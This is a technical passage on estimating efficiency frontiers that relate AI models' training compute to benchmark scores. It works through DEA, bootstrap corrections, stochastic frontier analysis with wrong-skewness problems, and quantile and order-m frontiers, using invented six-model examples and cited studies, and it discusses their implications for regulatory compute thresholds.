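All the methods except constant returns give C the same efficiency by score, because B used exactly the same compute, but they give different estimates of how much compute C could have saved. The free disposal hull shows no saving, because no recorded model reached a score of 28 with less than 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for a score of 50 also depends on the method, since no model in the data scored between 45 and 52.

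### What a mixture of training runs could mean

DEA assumes that every recorded pair of compute and score is feasible, meaning that another developer could repeat the result with the stated compute. Distilled models don't fully meet this assumption, because a developer without a suitable teacher model can't repeat their results with the compute recorded for the distilled model alone. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compared distilled models with models trained from scratch and found that the distilled ones were several orders of magnitude more efficient in every comparable pair. If an analyst includes distilled models and counts only the compute used in their own training, these models will form the frontier, and every model trained from scratch will look inefficient.

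A second assumption, free disposal, is that the best attainable score never falls as compute increases. This is fairly safe, because a developer with 10^25 FLOP available could train a copy of B and leave the rest unused.

The assumption about mixtures is much harder to defend, and only the free disposal hull avoids it. On a farm, it means that a farmer can sow half the land by one method and half by another, and both the inputs and the harvest will be the average of the two. Training runs can't be divided like that. On raw compute, an equal mixture of B and D would use 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP and score 46. A developer could get a score of 46 by sending half of the test questions to each model, but would first have to train both in full. That would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than training D alone, which scores 52. A company that trained many models could alternate between the two recipes and match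 the mixture's compute and score on average, but none of its models would score 46 with 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The mixture makes more sense as interpolation. Somebody could presumably train a medium-sized model by similar methods and get a score between B's and D's. The straight line then reflects a belief that the frontier is concave, meaning that each further step in compute adds no more to the score than the step before. Scaling laws give this some support on a logarithmic scale, at least among models trained by the same methods, but B and D may well have been trained by different ones.

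Concavity also fails when an ability appears suddenly. Suppose the best attainable score is 5 at 10^23 FLOP, 15 at 10^24 and 50 at 10^25. A straight line from the first point to the last passes through 27.5 at 10^24, nearly twice the true value. Scores on a single benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, and DEA overstates the frontier on the lower part of that curve even with perfect data.

### Small samples, noise and the ends of the data

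If the data are exact and the mixtures feasible, DEA can underestimate the frontier but not overestimate it, because every recorded model and every mixture of them lies on or below the true frontier. The envelope touches the true frontier only if some developer reached best practice. Suppose that models at some level of compute fall short of best practice by anything from 0 to 20 points, with every shortfall equally likely. On average, the best of four models will be 4 points short, and the best of 19 will be 1 point short.

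*Sensitivity Analysis of Efficiency Scores* (Simar and Wilson, 1995) reports that with one input, one output and n observations, this error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) for DEA with variable returns and n^(−1/2) for the free disposal hull. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many models with DEA and four times as many with the free disposal hull. With three inputs, it takes about 5.7 and 16 times as many, which is a reason to keep the list of inputs short.

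Those rates hold only if models are reasonably common right up to the frontier. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* gives a slower rate for cases where models become rare near it. If the density of models falls to zero in proportion to distance from the frontier, halving the staircase's error takes eight times as many models. This may be true of AI, since few developers have the best methods at any given time. A regulator who underestimates the frontier will set the threshold too high.

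Noise, however, pushes the estimate upward. Suppose that ten models all have a true score of 50% on a test of 200 questions. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best recorded score will be about 55% on average. With a hundred such models it will be about 59%, so in this case more data make the estimate worse. Low results don't offset the high ones, because they fall below the envelope and don't move it. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) compared several methods on simulated data with random errors and outliers, and in some of the simulations DEA put the frontier far above the true one.

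One bad score is enough to move the frontier in the six-model example. Suppose contamination raised B's score from 32 to 40. With the score corrected, B falls below the frontier on log compute, because the line from A to D passes through 36 at 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for a score of 40 then rises from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On raw compute it rises to 4.6 × 10^24, and under the free disposal hull to 10^25, because D is now the smallest model that reaches 40. The free disposal hull avoids doubtful mixtures but depends more on each individual model. C's efficiency on log compute also rises from 0.70 to 0.78, although C itself has not changed.

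Even a method designed to handle noise would need a lot of data. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) cites a proof that when errors follow a normal distribution, the best possible estimator of a frontier improves only with the logarithm of the sample size. If the error is proportional to 1/ln(n), going from 100 models to 10,000 halves it. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming particular shapes for the distributions of inefficiency and noise.

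DEA is weakest at the ends of the data. A used less compute than any other model, so under variable returns its efficiency is 1, and would be 1 even if it scored only 2. The frontier is flat above F, so the programme gives 60, F's score, as the best score attainable with 10^27 FLOP. It has no solution for the compute needed to score 61, because no mixture of recorded models scores that high. DEA therefore can't extrapolate, so it can't help a legislator set a threshold above the largest existing training runs.

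### What the bootstrap corrects

Simar and Wilson developed a way to estimate how far the DEA frontier lies below the true one. It is a form of bootstrap, a technique that imitates the process behind the data by generating many artificial samples. The procedure for AI models would go as follows:

1. Estimate the frontier and each model's efficiency.
2. Draw a new set of efficiencies at random from a smoothed version of the ones just estimated.
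3. Build an artificial data set by moving each model to the frontier and then back by the amount drawn for it.
4. Estimate a new frontier from the artificial data and measure the original models against it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times.

The artificial models all lie on or below the first estimated frontier, so the new frontiers do too. The average gap between the new frontiers and the first one is an estimate of how far the first frontier lies below the true one, and the analyst raises the first frontier by that amount. The spread of the new frontiers gives a confidence interval.

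Step 2 needs smoothing because DEA assigns an efficiency of exactly 1 to every model that defines the frontier, which is four of the six models in the example. If the analyst drew directly from those values, about two-thirds of the artificial models would sit on the old frontier, and the new frontier would drop too little. Simar and Wilson add a small random amount to each value drawn and reflect any result above 1 back below 1, so that 1.02 becomes 0.98.

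They tried the method on 19 electric utilities operating in 1978, with electricity as the output and labour, fuel and capital as inputs. DEA gave eight of the utilities an efficiency of 1.000. After 500 repetitions, the corrected figures for those eight were between 0.925 and 0.943. DEA had put another utility below the frontier at 0.960, but its corrected figure of 0.938 was higher than those of six of the eight. The intervals were wide, with a 95% range of 0.855 to 1.073 for one of the eight. A table that ranks AI models by raw DEA efficiency is open to the same doubts, especially near the top.

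The bootstrap corrects only for the small number of observations, and it always moves the frontier outwards. If noise has already put the frontier too high, the correction increases the error. For example, if B's true score was 32, a corrected efficiency of 0.93 would still raise the attainable score at 10^24 FLOP from 40 to 43. Simar and Wilson also assume that inefficiency follows the same distribution for every producer, an assumption they call very restrictive. Among AI models, it would mean that a university's small model and a leading company's largest one are equally likely to fall short of the frontier by a given proportion.

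### DEA studies of AI models

Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022) published an early application to language models, *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*. Their inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, and their outputs were speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine English comprehension tasks. Some of the 24 variants they tested differed only in learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

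Under constant returns, the only efficient variants were two simple baselines. One used word frequencies and scored 59% on GLUE, and the other used word vectors and scored 41%. The best variant of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 83%, and its efficiency was 0.50 under constant returns and 1 under variable returns. A badly chosen learning rate lowered the efficiency of BERT-large, another language model, from 0.84 to 0.31. But the training time covered only the adaptation to GLUE. Zhou and colleagues downloaded the larger models already pre-trained, so most of the compute used to train them is missing from the inputs.

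*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) used DEA to compare the environmental efficiency of AI models. The output was a composite score on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The inputs were the energy used per query and four measures of the data centre and its electricity supply, including water use and carbon intensity. Ordinary DEA judges each model by the weighting of the inputs that favours it most. The paper instead used cross-efficiency DEA, which also judges each model by the weightings that favour its competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886 and DeepSeek-R1 last with 0.058. R1 used a lot of energy, but energy per query is the only input that varies with the model itself. For DeepSeek, the other four were national averages for Chinese data centres, so the ranking partly reflects where companies run their models.

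*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applies data envelopment analysis to 318 models on sale in March 2026. The input is price, and the output is a quality score that Du describes as heuristic. Only two models were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The mean efficiency was 0.087, from which Du concludes that the typical model costs 11.5 times as much as it would at the frontier.

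That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of constant returns. Prices in the data vary by a factor of 15,000, while quality scores run only from 35 to 95. Even if the two frontier models had the lowest quality score, a model with the highest score and a price of $1 could not have an efficiency above 0.027. To count as efficient, it would need a quality score of at least 3,500. Du's main results therefore mostly rank models by how cheap they are. Assuming variable returns gave a noticeably different ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings.

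Constant returns make more sense when the output is a number of correct answers, because two attempts at a problem cost twice as much as one and yield twice as many correct answers on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) used this kind of output in *Cost-of-Pass*, which builds on Farrell's theory but doesn't use DEA. They divided the cost of one attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer, then took the cheapest model for each problem, or a human expert where that was cheaper. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the expected cost of a correct answer was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert available, compared with $15.33 with the small Llama-3.1-8B and the same expert.

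Newer work still covers only the costs of using AI. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) scores 39 organisations on how well they use tokens, and compares each with random subsets of its peers so that one outlier can't set the standard. *CP-Agent* (2026) applies DEA with variable returns to methods of solving programming problems with a given model. The input is the cost per problem and the output is the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Mixtures are achievable in this setting, because a user can send half the problems to each of two methods and get the average of their costs per problem and success rates.

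None of these studies uses training compute as its only input. *CP-Agent*'s justification for mixtures would not apply to an analysis that did, because a developer pays the full cost of a training run once, however many questions the model later answers.

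## Stochastic frontier analysis: separating inefficiency from noise

Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) accounts for random variation in scores, which DEA ignores. It is a regression with two error terms, noise, which can raise or lower a score, and inefficiency, which can only lower it. To separate the two, an analyst has to assume a probability distribution for each, and AI data fit several of the usual assumptions poorly.

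### A regression with two errors

Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, introduced the method. Meeusen and van den Broeck (1977), in *Efficiency Estimation from Cobb-Douglas Production Functions with Composed Error*, published a very similar model the same year. For AI models, we can write it as

y = f(z) + v − u,

where y is a model's score, z is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute and f(z) is the frontier. Noise, v, averages zero. Inefficiency, u, is never negative. Aigner and colleagues gave the example of a farmer who loses a crop to drought. Older frontier methods would count that farmer as inefficient, while SFA can put the loss down to bad luck. For a language model, v would cover luck in the training run and in the choice of test questions, while poor data or outdated methods would belong to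 u.

A lucky model with little inefficiency can score above f(z), so the SFA frontier is closer to what a competent developer could reliably reach than to the best score on record. That suits a regulator if the noise comes from testing, because an easy set of questions doesn't make a model more capable. But a developer who gets lucky in training ends up with a better model. If training luck has a standard deviation of 3 points, about one fully efficient model in 44 will be more than 6 points above f(z). SFA estimates only the total noise, so it can't separate testing noise from training luck.

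The usual version assumes that v is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_v and that u is half-normal, meaning it is distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. Small shortfalls are then the most common and large ones are rare, with an average of about 0.80σ_u. Meeusen and van den Broeck used an exponential distribution for u, which also peaks at zero but has a longer tail.

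### Why skewness identifies inefficiency

Each model provides only one residual, ε = v − u, its distance above or below the frontier. In the half-normal case, the probability density of that residual is

g(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ), with σ² = σ_u² + σ_v² and λ = σ_u/σ_v.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The last factor tilts the bell curve towards negative residuals. If σ_v is 3 and σ_u is 6, a score 6 points below the frontier is about 26 times as likely as one 6 points above it. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln g(ε) over all models, and software searches for the frontier, σ_u and σ_v that maximise it.

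The lopsidedness of the residuals is what allows the search to find σ_u. An ordinary regression on the same data gets the slope right, provided inefficiency doesn't vary with compute, but its line runs below the frontier by the average inefficiency. The overall spread of the residuals can't show how far below, because noise and inefficiency both add to it. But noise is symmetric, while inefficiency gives the residuals a longer lower tail. The third central moment, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measures this:

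third moment of ε = −0.218σ_u³.

An analyst can also estimate the frontier from the residuals of the ordinary regression, without maximizing a likelihood. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 22.1 and a third moment of −47. Dividing 47 by 0.218 and taking the cube root gives σ_u = 6. Half-normal inefficiency has a variance of 0.363σ_u², or 13.1. The remaining 9 is the variance of the noise, so σ_v is 3. Average inefficiency is 0.80 × 6, or 4.8 points, and the analyst raises the regression line by that amount to get the frontier.

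Cubing the residuals makes the estimate sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 100, one model 17 points below the line contributes −49 to the third moment, which is enough to produce the whole result. Another model 17 points above the line would cancel that contribution.

When Aigner and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, they called the results "not particularly encouraging". In one set of simulations with 100 observations each, the estimates of σ_u² averaged 0.29 when the true value was 0.55, and the estimates of the frontier's height averaged 0.62 when the true value was 1.0. Underestimating the frontier's height would lead a regulator to underestimate what a given amount of compute can achieve.

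In their two real examples, both American, inefficiency made up only about 0.4% of the total error variance for metal manufacturing and 0.5% for farming, so the frontier nearly coincided with the ordinary regression line. The data were state averages, which may have hidden differences between individual factories and farms.

### Dividing one model's gap

Regulators may also want to know how much of a particular model's shortfall is inefficiency. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, worked out what a residual reveals about u. Given ε, inefficiency follows a normal distribution cut off at zero. Before the cut, its mean and variance are

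μ* = −εσ_u²/σ² and σ*² = σ_u²σ_v²/σ².

The expected inefficiency is then

E(u | ε) = μ* + σ* φ(μ*/σ*)/Φ(μ*/σ*).

For the six invented models, we assume the frontier is 40 + 12(z − 24), with σ_v = 3 and σ_u = 6, because six models are too few to estimate both the line and the two variances.

Model C has a log compute of 24 and scored 28, so its residual is −12. Since σ_u² is 36 and σ² is 45, μ* is 12 × 36/45, or 9.6. The correction for the cut at zero is negligible this far from the frontier, so SFA attributes 9.6 of the 12 points to inefficiency and the rest to noise. A tenfold increase in compute raises this frontier by 12 points, so C's compute factor is 10^(9.6/12), or about 6.3. Counting the full gap as inefficiency would have given a factor of 10.

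| Model | Points below frontier | Expected inefficiency | Compute factor from full gap | Compute factor from expected inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| B | 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 12 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| D | 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| E | 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| F | 4 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

B lies exactly on the frontier, yet the formula assigns it 2.1 points of inefficiency. B could have got there with no luck and no inefficiency, or with good luck that offset some inefficiency. It couldn't have got there with bad luck, because inefficiency can't be negative. The formula averages the inefficiency over these possibilities, so the result is positive. Even a model 6 points above the frontier would be assigned 1.1 points.

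DEA rated A as fully efficient. Here A is 8 points below the frontier, but only because a straight line through B and D reaches 28 at 10^23 FLOP. If the true frontier bends downwards there, A may be as good as any model trained with that much compute.

The split between inefficiency and noise is also very uncertain for a single model. C's inefficiency has a 95% range of 4.3 to 14.9 points, equivalent to a compute factor of 2.3 to 17. Data on more models would not narrow this range, because they contain no information about C's luck. Jondrow and colleagues found similar uncertainty about individual plants in a study of 111 American power plants, where σ_u²/σ_v² was 4.4, close to the 4 assumed here. The least efficient plant produced an estimated 31% less than it could have, with a 95% range of 24% to 38%.

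Even those ranges treat σ_u, σ_v and the frontier as known. With C's residual still at −12, cutting σ_u to 3 would lower its expected inefficiency to 6.0 points and its compute factor to 3.2. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) proves that a smaller σ_u never raises the inefficiency assigned to a given residual. Changing the distribution of inefficiency matters less here. An exponential distribution with the same average would give an expected inefficiency of 10.1 points for C and 1.8 for B.

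Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, tested how often the usual confidence intervals contain the true value. With 100 observations and equal σ_u and σ_v, nominal 95% intervals for a typical producer's expected efficiency did so only 65% of the time. Intervals from their bootstrap, which redraws both noise and inefficiency from the fitted distributions, did so 98% of the time.

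### When the method finds no inefficiency

In SFA, the residuals should have a longer lower tail. If the upper tail is longer, the likelihood is highest at σ_u = 0, so the estimated inefficiency is zero for every producer and the frontier coincides with the average line. Economists call this the wrong skewness problem.

An ordinary regression on the six models gives a slope of 13.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The residuals are skewed in the wrong direction for SFA, with an average cube of +8.7. SFA fitted to these models would therefore attribute all of C's shortfall to bad luck. It would put the frontier at 10^24 FLOP at 34, although B scored 40 with that much compute.

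Wrong skewness often arises by chance. Simar and Wilson drew 1,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size and σ_u²/σ_v², and every sample included some true inefficiency. The table gives the percentage of samples with the wrong skewness.

| Observations | σ_u²/σ_v² = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 45.5 | 38.1 | 21.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
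| 200 | 37.2 | 22.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wrong skewness is common in real data too. *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2023) cites a study of 1,318 industry samples from five countries in which 27% were affected. A later review of 117 published studies found no cases. Papadopoulos and Parmeter suspect that researchers have been abandoning affected samples, which would make SFA look more reliable in published work than it is.

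Economists disagree about what to do when the residuals have the wrong skewness. Simar and Wilson argue that it is not evidence of a bad model and that researchers should collect more data. Changing the model after seeing the residuals would invalidate the usual tests. Papadopoulos and Parmeter reply that the skewness may be real. In an industry where most firms are inefficient and only a few are near the frontier, inefficiency has a long tail on the low side, which gives the residuals a long tail on the high side.

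In AI, most developers may well fall short of the best methods. Suppose that one developer in five has the best methods and the other four fall 10 points short. With enough data, the residuals will almost certainly have the wrong skewness, and SFA will then find no inefficiency and place the frontier 8 points too low. If capability rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a threshold based on that frontier would be 4.6 times too high, and more data wouldn't correct the error. The half-normal assumption makes sense where competition drives out poor performers, but a database of AI models keeps every weak model anyone has released. An analyst who gets the wrong skewness with AI data should therefore seriously consider that the half-normal assumption may be wrong.

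### How AI data strain the assumptions

SFA assumes that only the output is noisy, so an error in a model's compute makes its residual wrong too. For records that Epoch AI labels "confident", the error in log compute has a standard deviation of about 0.29. At 12 points per unit of log compute, this adds noise of about 3.5 points, more than the 3 assumed for the six models. The ratio σ_u²/σ_v² would fall from 4 to about 1.7. With records labelled "likely", it would fall to about 0.6, and according to Simar and Wilson's figures, between 30% and 40% of samples of 100 models would then have the wrong skewness. Compute errors also flatten the slope, which this calculation leaves out.

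Contamination raises the frontier in DEA but can lower it in SFA, because it skews the noise upwards. Suppose one model in ten has seen enough of the test questions to gain 10 points. This adds 72 to the third moment, which outweighs the −47 from inefficiency, so SFA estimates that all models are efficient. The estimated frontier is then 3.8 points too low, and a threshold based on it would be twice as high as it should be.

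Scores have a ceiling, which skews the noise in the other direction. A model that gets 97% of questions right on average will make about six mistakes on a 200-question test. Chance can add many more than six mistakes but can remove only about six, so the model's scores have a longer lower tail. In a large group of such models with no inefficiency, SFA would still estimate an average shortfall of about 1.2 points.

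The logit transformation removes the ceiling but reverses the skewness. Making three mistakes instead of six raises the logit by 0.71, while making nine lowers it by only 0.42. Chance alone can therefore look like inefficiency when scores are in percentages, and can hide real inefficiency when they are in logits. The noise also varies with the score. Its standard deviation is about three times as large at 97% as at 50%, whereas the basic model assumes the same σ_v at every score. Logits work best on benchmarks where most models are well short of a perfect score.

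The likelihood multiplies the densities of all the models, which assumes that their errors are independent. But fine-tuned versions of one base model share its flaws and the luck of its training run. Mertens and colleagues used 770 leaderboard entries from 211 base models. If versions of the same base share 80% of their residual variance, those entries give about as much information about an average as 250 independent ones would, and less if a handful of base models account for most of the entries.

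Different base models from one family may not be independent either. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that capability follows log compute closely within each model family, with a squared correlation above 0.9. Models in the same family will therefore tend to fall short of the frontier together. Keeping only one version of each base model would help, but it shouldn't be the highest-scoring one, since that would select for luck.

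Inefficiency probably also varies with compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales, so developers with old methods would fall further behind as they scaled up. Suppose the average shortfall rises from 2 points at 10^23 FLOP to 8 points at 10^26. The regression line would then gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of the frontier's 12, and shifting the line up by a constant would not correct its slope.

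The bias can also go the other way. The developers who can afford large training runs may be the most careful ones. They may also have chosen to train larger models because their algorithms were better. Ho and colleagues expected a steeper slope across all models than within a model family, because the pooled slope partly reflects better algorithms.

### Skewed noise, covariates, panels and StoNED

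One remedy for contamination is to allow skewed noise. Badunenko and Henderson (2023), in *Production analysis with asymmetric noise*, use a distribution for v that can be skewed in either direction, and mention one-sided measurement error as a reason for it. They applied the model to American textile industries for each year from 1958 to 2011. In about half of the years, standard SFA found no inefficiency but their model found some. The model needs at least 200 observations to estimate the skewness of the noise reliably. If v is skewed upward and u downward, the model can separate them only by the exact shapes assumed for their distributions, so removing contaminated scores beforehand would be safer.

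Inefficiency can also depend on covariates, which are other recorded facts about a producer. *A Model for Technical Inefficiency Effects in a Stochastic Frontier Production Function* makes u a function of them, and they may include the inputs. For AI models, the covariates could be the release date, whether the model was distilled, and training compute. Stata's *frontier* command similarly lets the variances of the noise and the inefficiency each depend on covariates, so an analyst could allow more noise for short tests and more inefficiency for large models.

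This flexibility requires more data. If large models score lower than expected, the frontier may be flatter than the analyst thought, or large models may be less efficient. When compute appears in both the frontier and the inefficiency term, the analyst can distinguish these explanations only by the shape of the residuals at each level of compute, and there are few models at the highest levels.

Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, start from the problem that a producer's inefficiency remains uncertain however many other producers are in the sample. Panel data address this by following the same producers over several periods, so that each producer's noise averages out. A developer trains a given model only once, so in an AI panel the producer would have to be the developer or the model family. If a developer's four models are equally inefficient, averaging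 their residuals cuts the noise from 3 points to 1.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate developer effects of this kind, though not as part of an SFA.

The simplest panel model doesn't require the half-normal assumption. It treats the developer with the highest average residual as fully efficient and measures the others against it. But the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, as in DEA. The model also assumes that a developer's inefficiency stays constant, which is implausible when methods change every few months. Kumbhakar's *Time-varying technical inefficiency* lets inefficiency change over time, but this requires longer records. Ho and colleagues had only about five models per family to estimate the effect of compute.

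The remaining assumption is the straight line. StoNED, short for stochastic nonparametric envelopment of data, replaces it with a curve that has no set formula. *pyStoNED* (2021), which describes software for the method, gives four steps:

1. Fit a curve through the middle of the data by least squares, requiring only that it rise with compute and bend downwards, or at least not upwards.
2. Estimate the average inefficiency from the residuals.
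3. Raise the curve by that amount to get the frontier.
4. Estimate each producer's inefficiency from its residual, as Jondrow and colleagues do.

StoNED's first step combines DEA's flexible shape with SFA's tolerance of noise, so a single high score pulls the curve up a little instead of defining it. But the curve still cannot bend upwards, which causes the same problem as in DEA when an ability appears suddenly. The second step usually relies on skewness and an assumed distribution, so StoNED can also find no inefficiency where there is some. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* fits the curve and the variances together and lets the analyst choose the shape restrictions, but it still assumes that inefficiency follows a half-normal distribution.

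None of these extensions has settled which assumptions to make. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) still describes choosing the form of the frontier and the distribution of the noise as a big challenge.

### The data a study would need

No published study appears to have used SFA to relate language models' capability to their training compute. Epoch AI used stochastic frontier regression to check a comparison of how long GPT and Claude models take to start answering long prompts, with the one-sided error representing extra delays such as queueing.

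Mertens and colleagues' data come closest to what an SFA study would need, since they relate logit scores to log compute for hundreds of models. An analyst could already fit SFA to these data, but the shared base models and estimated compute figures would make the split between noise and inefficiency hard to trust.

A convincing study would need several hundred separately trained base models, with compute figures from their developers and one rule for counting compute. Every model would have to take the same tests under the same conditions, preferably with questions written after its training ended. The records would also need each model's release date, developer and any teacher model, so that the analyst could compare similar models. The analyst would need to know what data each model was trained on to tell whether a shortfall came from poor data or poor methods. *The Economics of AI Training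 Data* (2025) notes that no public data set links companies' training data to their models' performance.

Measuring the noise directly would reduce the dependence on skewness. Repeating a test with new questions shows how much scores vary by chance, and training the same small model several times shows how much they vary between training runs. If these experiments gave a σ_v of 3 and the residual variance was 22.1, the analyst could subtract the noise variance of 9 and attribute the other 13.1 to inefficiency, regardless of which way the residuals were skewed. The analyst would then need the half-normal assumption only to convert that variance into an average shortfall. Repeated training is affordable only for small models, so the analyst would have to assume that scores vary by a similar amount between training runs at 10^25 FLOP.

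## Quantile frontiers: the score that few models exceed

A quantile frontier is a curve that a chosen high share of models, such as 98%, score below at each level of compute. With enough models, a few outliers have little effect on the curve, whereas they can distort a DEA frontier. Unlike SFA, the method does not require assuming a distribution for noise or inefficiency. It appears to be the only one of the three methods that researchers have applied to language models with training compute as the input. But the analyst has to choose the share, and the curve depends on which models developers release.

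### Weighting the errors

Ordinary regression treats a point above the line and a point equally far below it alike. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, introduced a method that can treat them differently. It minimises what Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe as an asymmetrically weighted sum of absolute errors. If r is a model's score minus the value of the line, the loss at quantile level τ is

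ρ(r) = τ × r if r is positive, and (1 − τ) × |r| if r is negative.

This is the pinball loss. At τ = 0.5, points above and below the line are weighted equally, so the line runs through the median. At τ = 0.98, a point above the line adds 49 times as much to the loss as a point equally far below it.

These weights put about 2% of the models above the line. Raising the line slightly reduces the loss by 0.98 per unit for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 per unit for each model below it. The two effects balance when 2% of the models are above the line and 98% are below.

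On the six invented models, the 0.98 quantile line passes through B and D. This is the line the SFA example took as given, 40 + 12(z − 24), where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The other four models lie 8, 12, 7 and 4 points below it, so the total loss is 0.02 × 31, or 0.62. The ordinary regression line has a loss of 10.3, nearly all of it from B and D, which lie above it. At 10^27 FLOP the quantile line gives a score of 76, while DEA stays at 60, the best score on record. The higher figure depends entirely on assuming that the line stays straight beyond F.

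Six models are far too few to estimate a 98th percentile. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou, 2022) gives the rule that the share of points above the fitted curve is at most 1 − τ. With fewer than 50 models, 2% is less than one model, so no model can be above a 0.98 curve. On the six models, any τ above about 0.83 gives the same line, and one inaccurate score can move it as easily as it moves a DEA frontier. If B's score fell from 40 to 32 after a correction for contamination, the line would pass through A and D instead. This steeper line would raise the prediction at 10^27 FLOP from 76 to 84.

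Fitting the line to the logits of the scores keeps the predicted scores below 100. Quantiles, unlike averages, are easy to convert between scores and logits, because a score that exceeds 98% of the others still does so after any transformation that keeps the scores in order. The logit line for the six models also passes through B and D. Converted back to scores, it gives 74 at 10^27 FLOP and 88 at 10^29, where the straight line reaches 100.

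Analysts who don't want to assume a formula for the curve can use convex quantile regression. It requires only that the curve rise and never bend upwards, as in the first step of StoNED. Dai and colleagues warn that it may have several equally good solutions when producers use exactly the same amount of input, as fine-tuned versions of one base model normally do. Expectile regression weights squared errors instead of absolute ones and gives a single fitted curve, which the analyst can match to a quantile. In Dai and colleagues' simulations, this indirect method generally estimated quantiles more accurately than convex quantile regression.

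### The best of several random rivals

Production economists found another way to estimate a frontier that ignores a few extreme cases. *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation* (Cazals, Florens and Simar, 2001) replaces the best recorded output with the expected best output among m producers drawn at random from those that use no more than a given input. The analyst chooses m, and the result is called an order-m frontier.

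At 10^24 FLOP in the example, the eligible models are A, B and C, with scores of 20, 40 and 28. If we draw two models with replacement (m = 2), the better one is B with probability 5/9, C with probability 3/9 and A with probability 1/9. The order-2 frontier is the expected best score, (5 × 40 + 3 × 28 + 20)/9, or about 33.8. As m grows, the frontier approaches 40, the value of the free disposal hull.

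Aragon, Daouia and Thomas-Agnan (2003), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed taking a quantile of the same group's scores instead, which gives an order-α frontier. At α = 0.98, it is the score that 2% of the models with equal or less compute exceed. Daouia and Gijbels, in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling*, found that an order-α frontier is the median best of m draws when α = (1/2)^(1/m). The 98th percentile is therefore the score that the best of about 34 random draws exceeds half the time.

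Bad data affects the two frontiers differently. Daouia and Gijbels proved that a single extreme value can move an order-m frontier arbitrarily far, whatever m is, although the maximum possible test score limits the shift here. A 0.98 order-α frontier based on 200 models can withstand four such values but not five. Beyond its limit, the order-α frontier is less resistant than the order-m frontier, so Daouia and Gijbels advise computing both and checking whether they agree.

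The comparison group is a bigger problem for AI models. Both methods compare a model with every model that used the same compute or less, and small models far outnumber large ones. Suppose a database holds 950 small models and 50 models trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and every large model outscores every small one. The 0.98 order-α frontier at 10^25 FLOP leaves 20 of the 1,000 models above it. All 20 are large, so 40% of the models at that level of compute exceed a frontier that only 2% are supposed to exceed.

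Cazals and colleagues estimated the lowest labour cost of delivering a given volume of mail at about 10,000 French post offices. They set m to 30, which corresponds to a quantile level of about 0.98, yet 27% of the offices did better than the frontier. Each office's comparison group included all the larger offices, which used more labour. Dai and colleagues also found that order-α frontiers could fail to split the data in the intended proportions, and that the frontier did not always rise with the inputs in an application to American power plants. Quantile regression is the better choice for training compute because it estimates the percentile at a given level of compute.

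### Noise and inefficiency in one percentile

A quantile frontier does not separate noise from inefficiency. Consider two groups of developers whose models were all trained with 10^24 FLOP. In the first group, every model has a true score of 50, and testing noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the 98th percentile of measured scores is about 60 even though no model is that good. In the second group, there is no noise, and one developer in 50 has methods good enough to score above 60 every time. A 0.98 curve would be the same for both groups, but a regulator concerned about models that can score 60 should worry only about the second.

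Jradi, Parmeter and Ruggiero (2019), in *Quantile estimation of the stochastic frontier model*, showed that the SFA frontier corresponds to one specific quantile of output. Which quantile it is depends on how inefficiency compares with noise. In the half-normal model it is

1/2 + arctan(σ_u/σ_v)/π.

With the values assumed for the six models, σ_u = 6 and σ_v = 3, the SFA frontier lies at the 0.85 quantile. A 0.98 quantile curve would lie about 3.7 points above it, and a threshold based on that curve would be about half as high as one based on the SFA frontier. The two curves would coincide only if σ_u were about 16 times σ_v.

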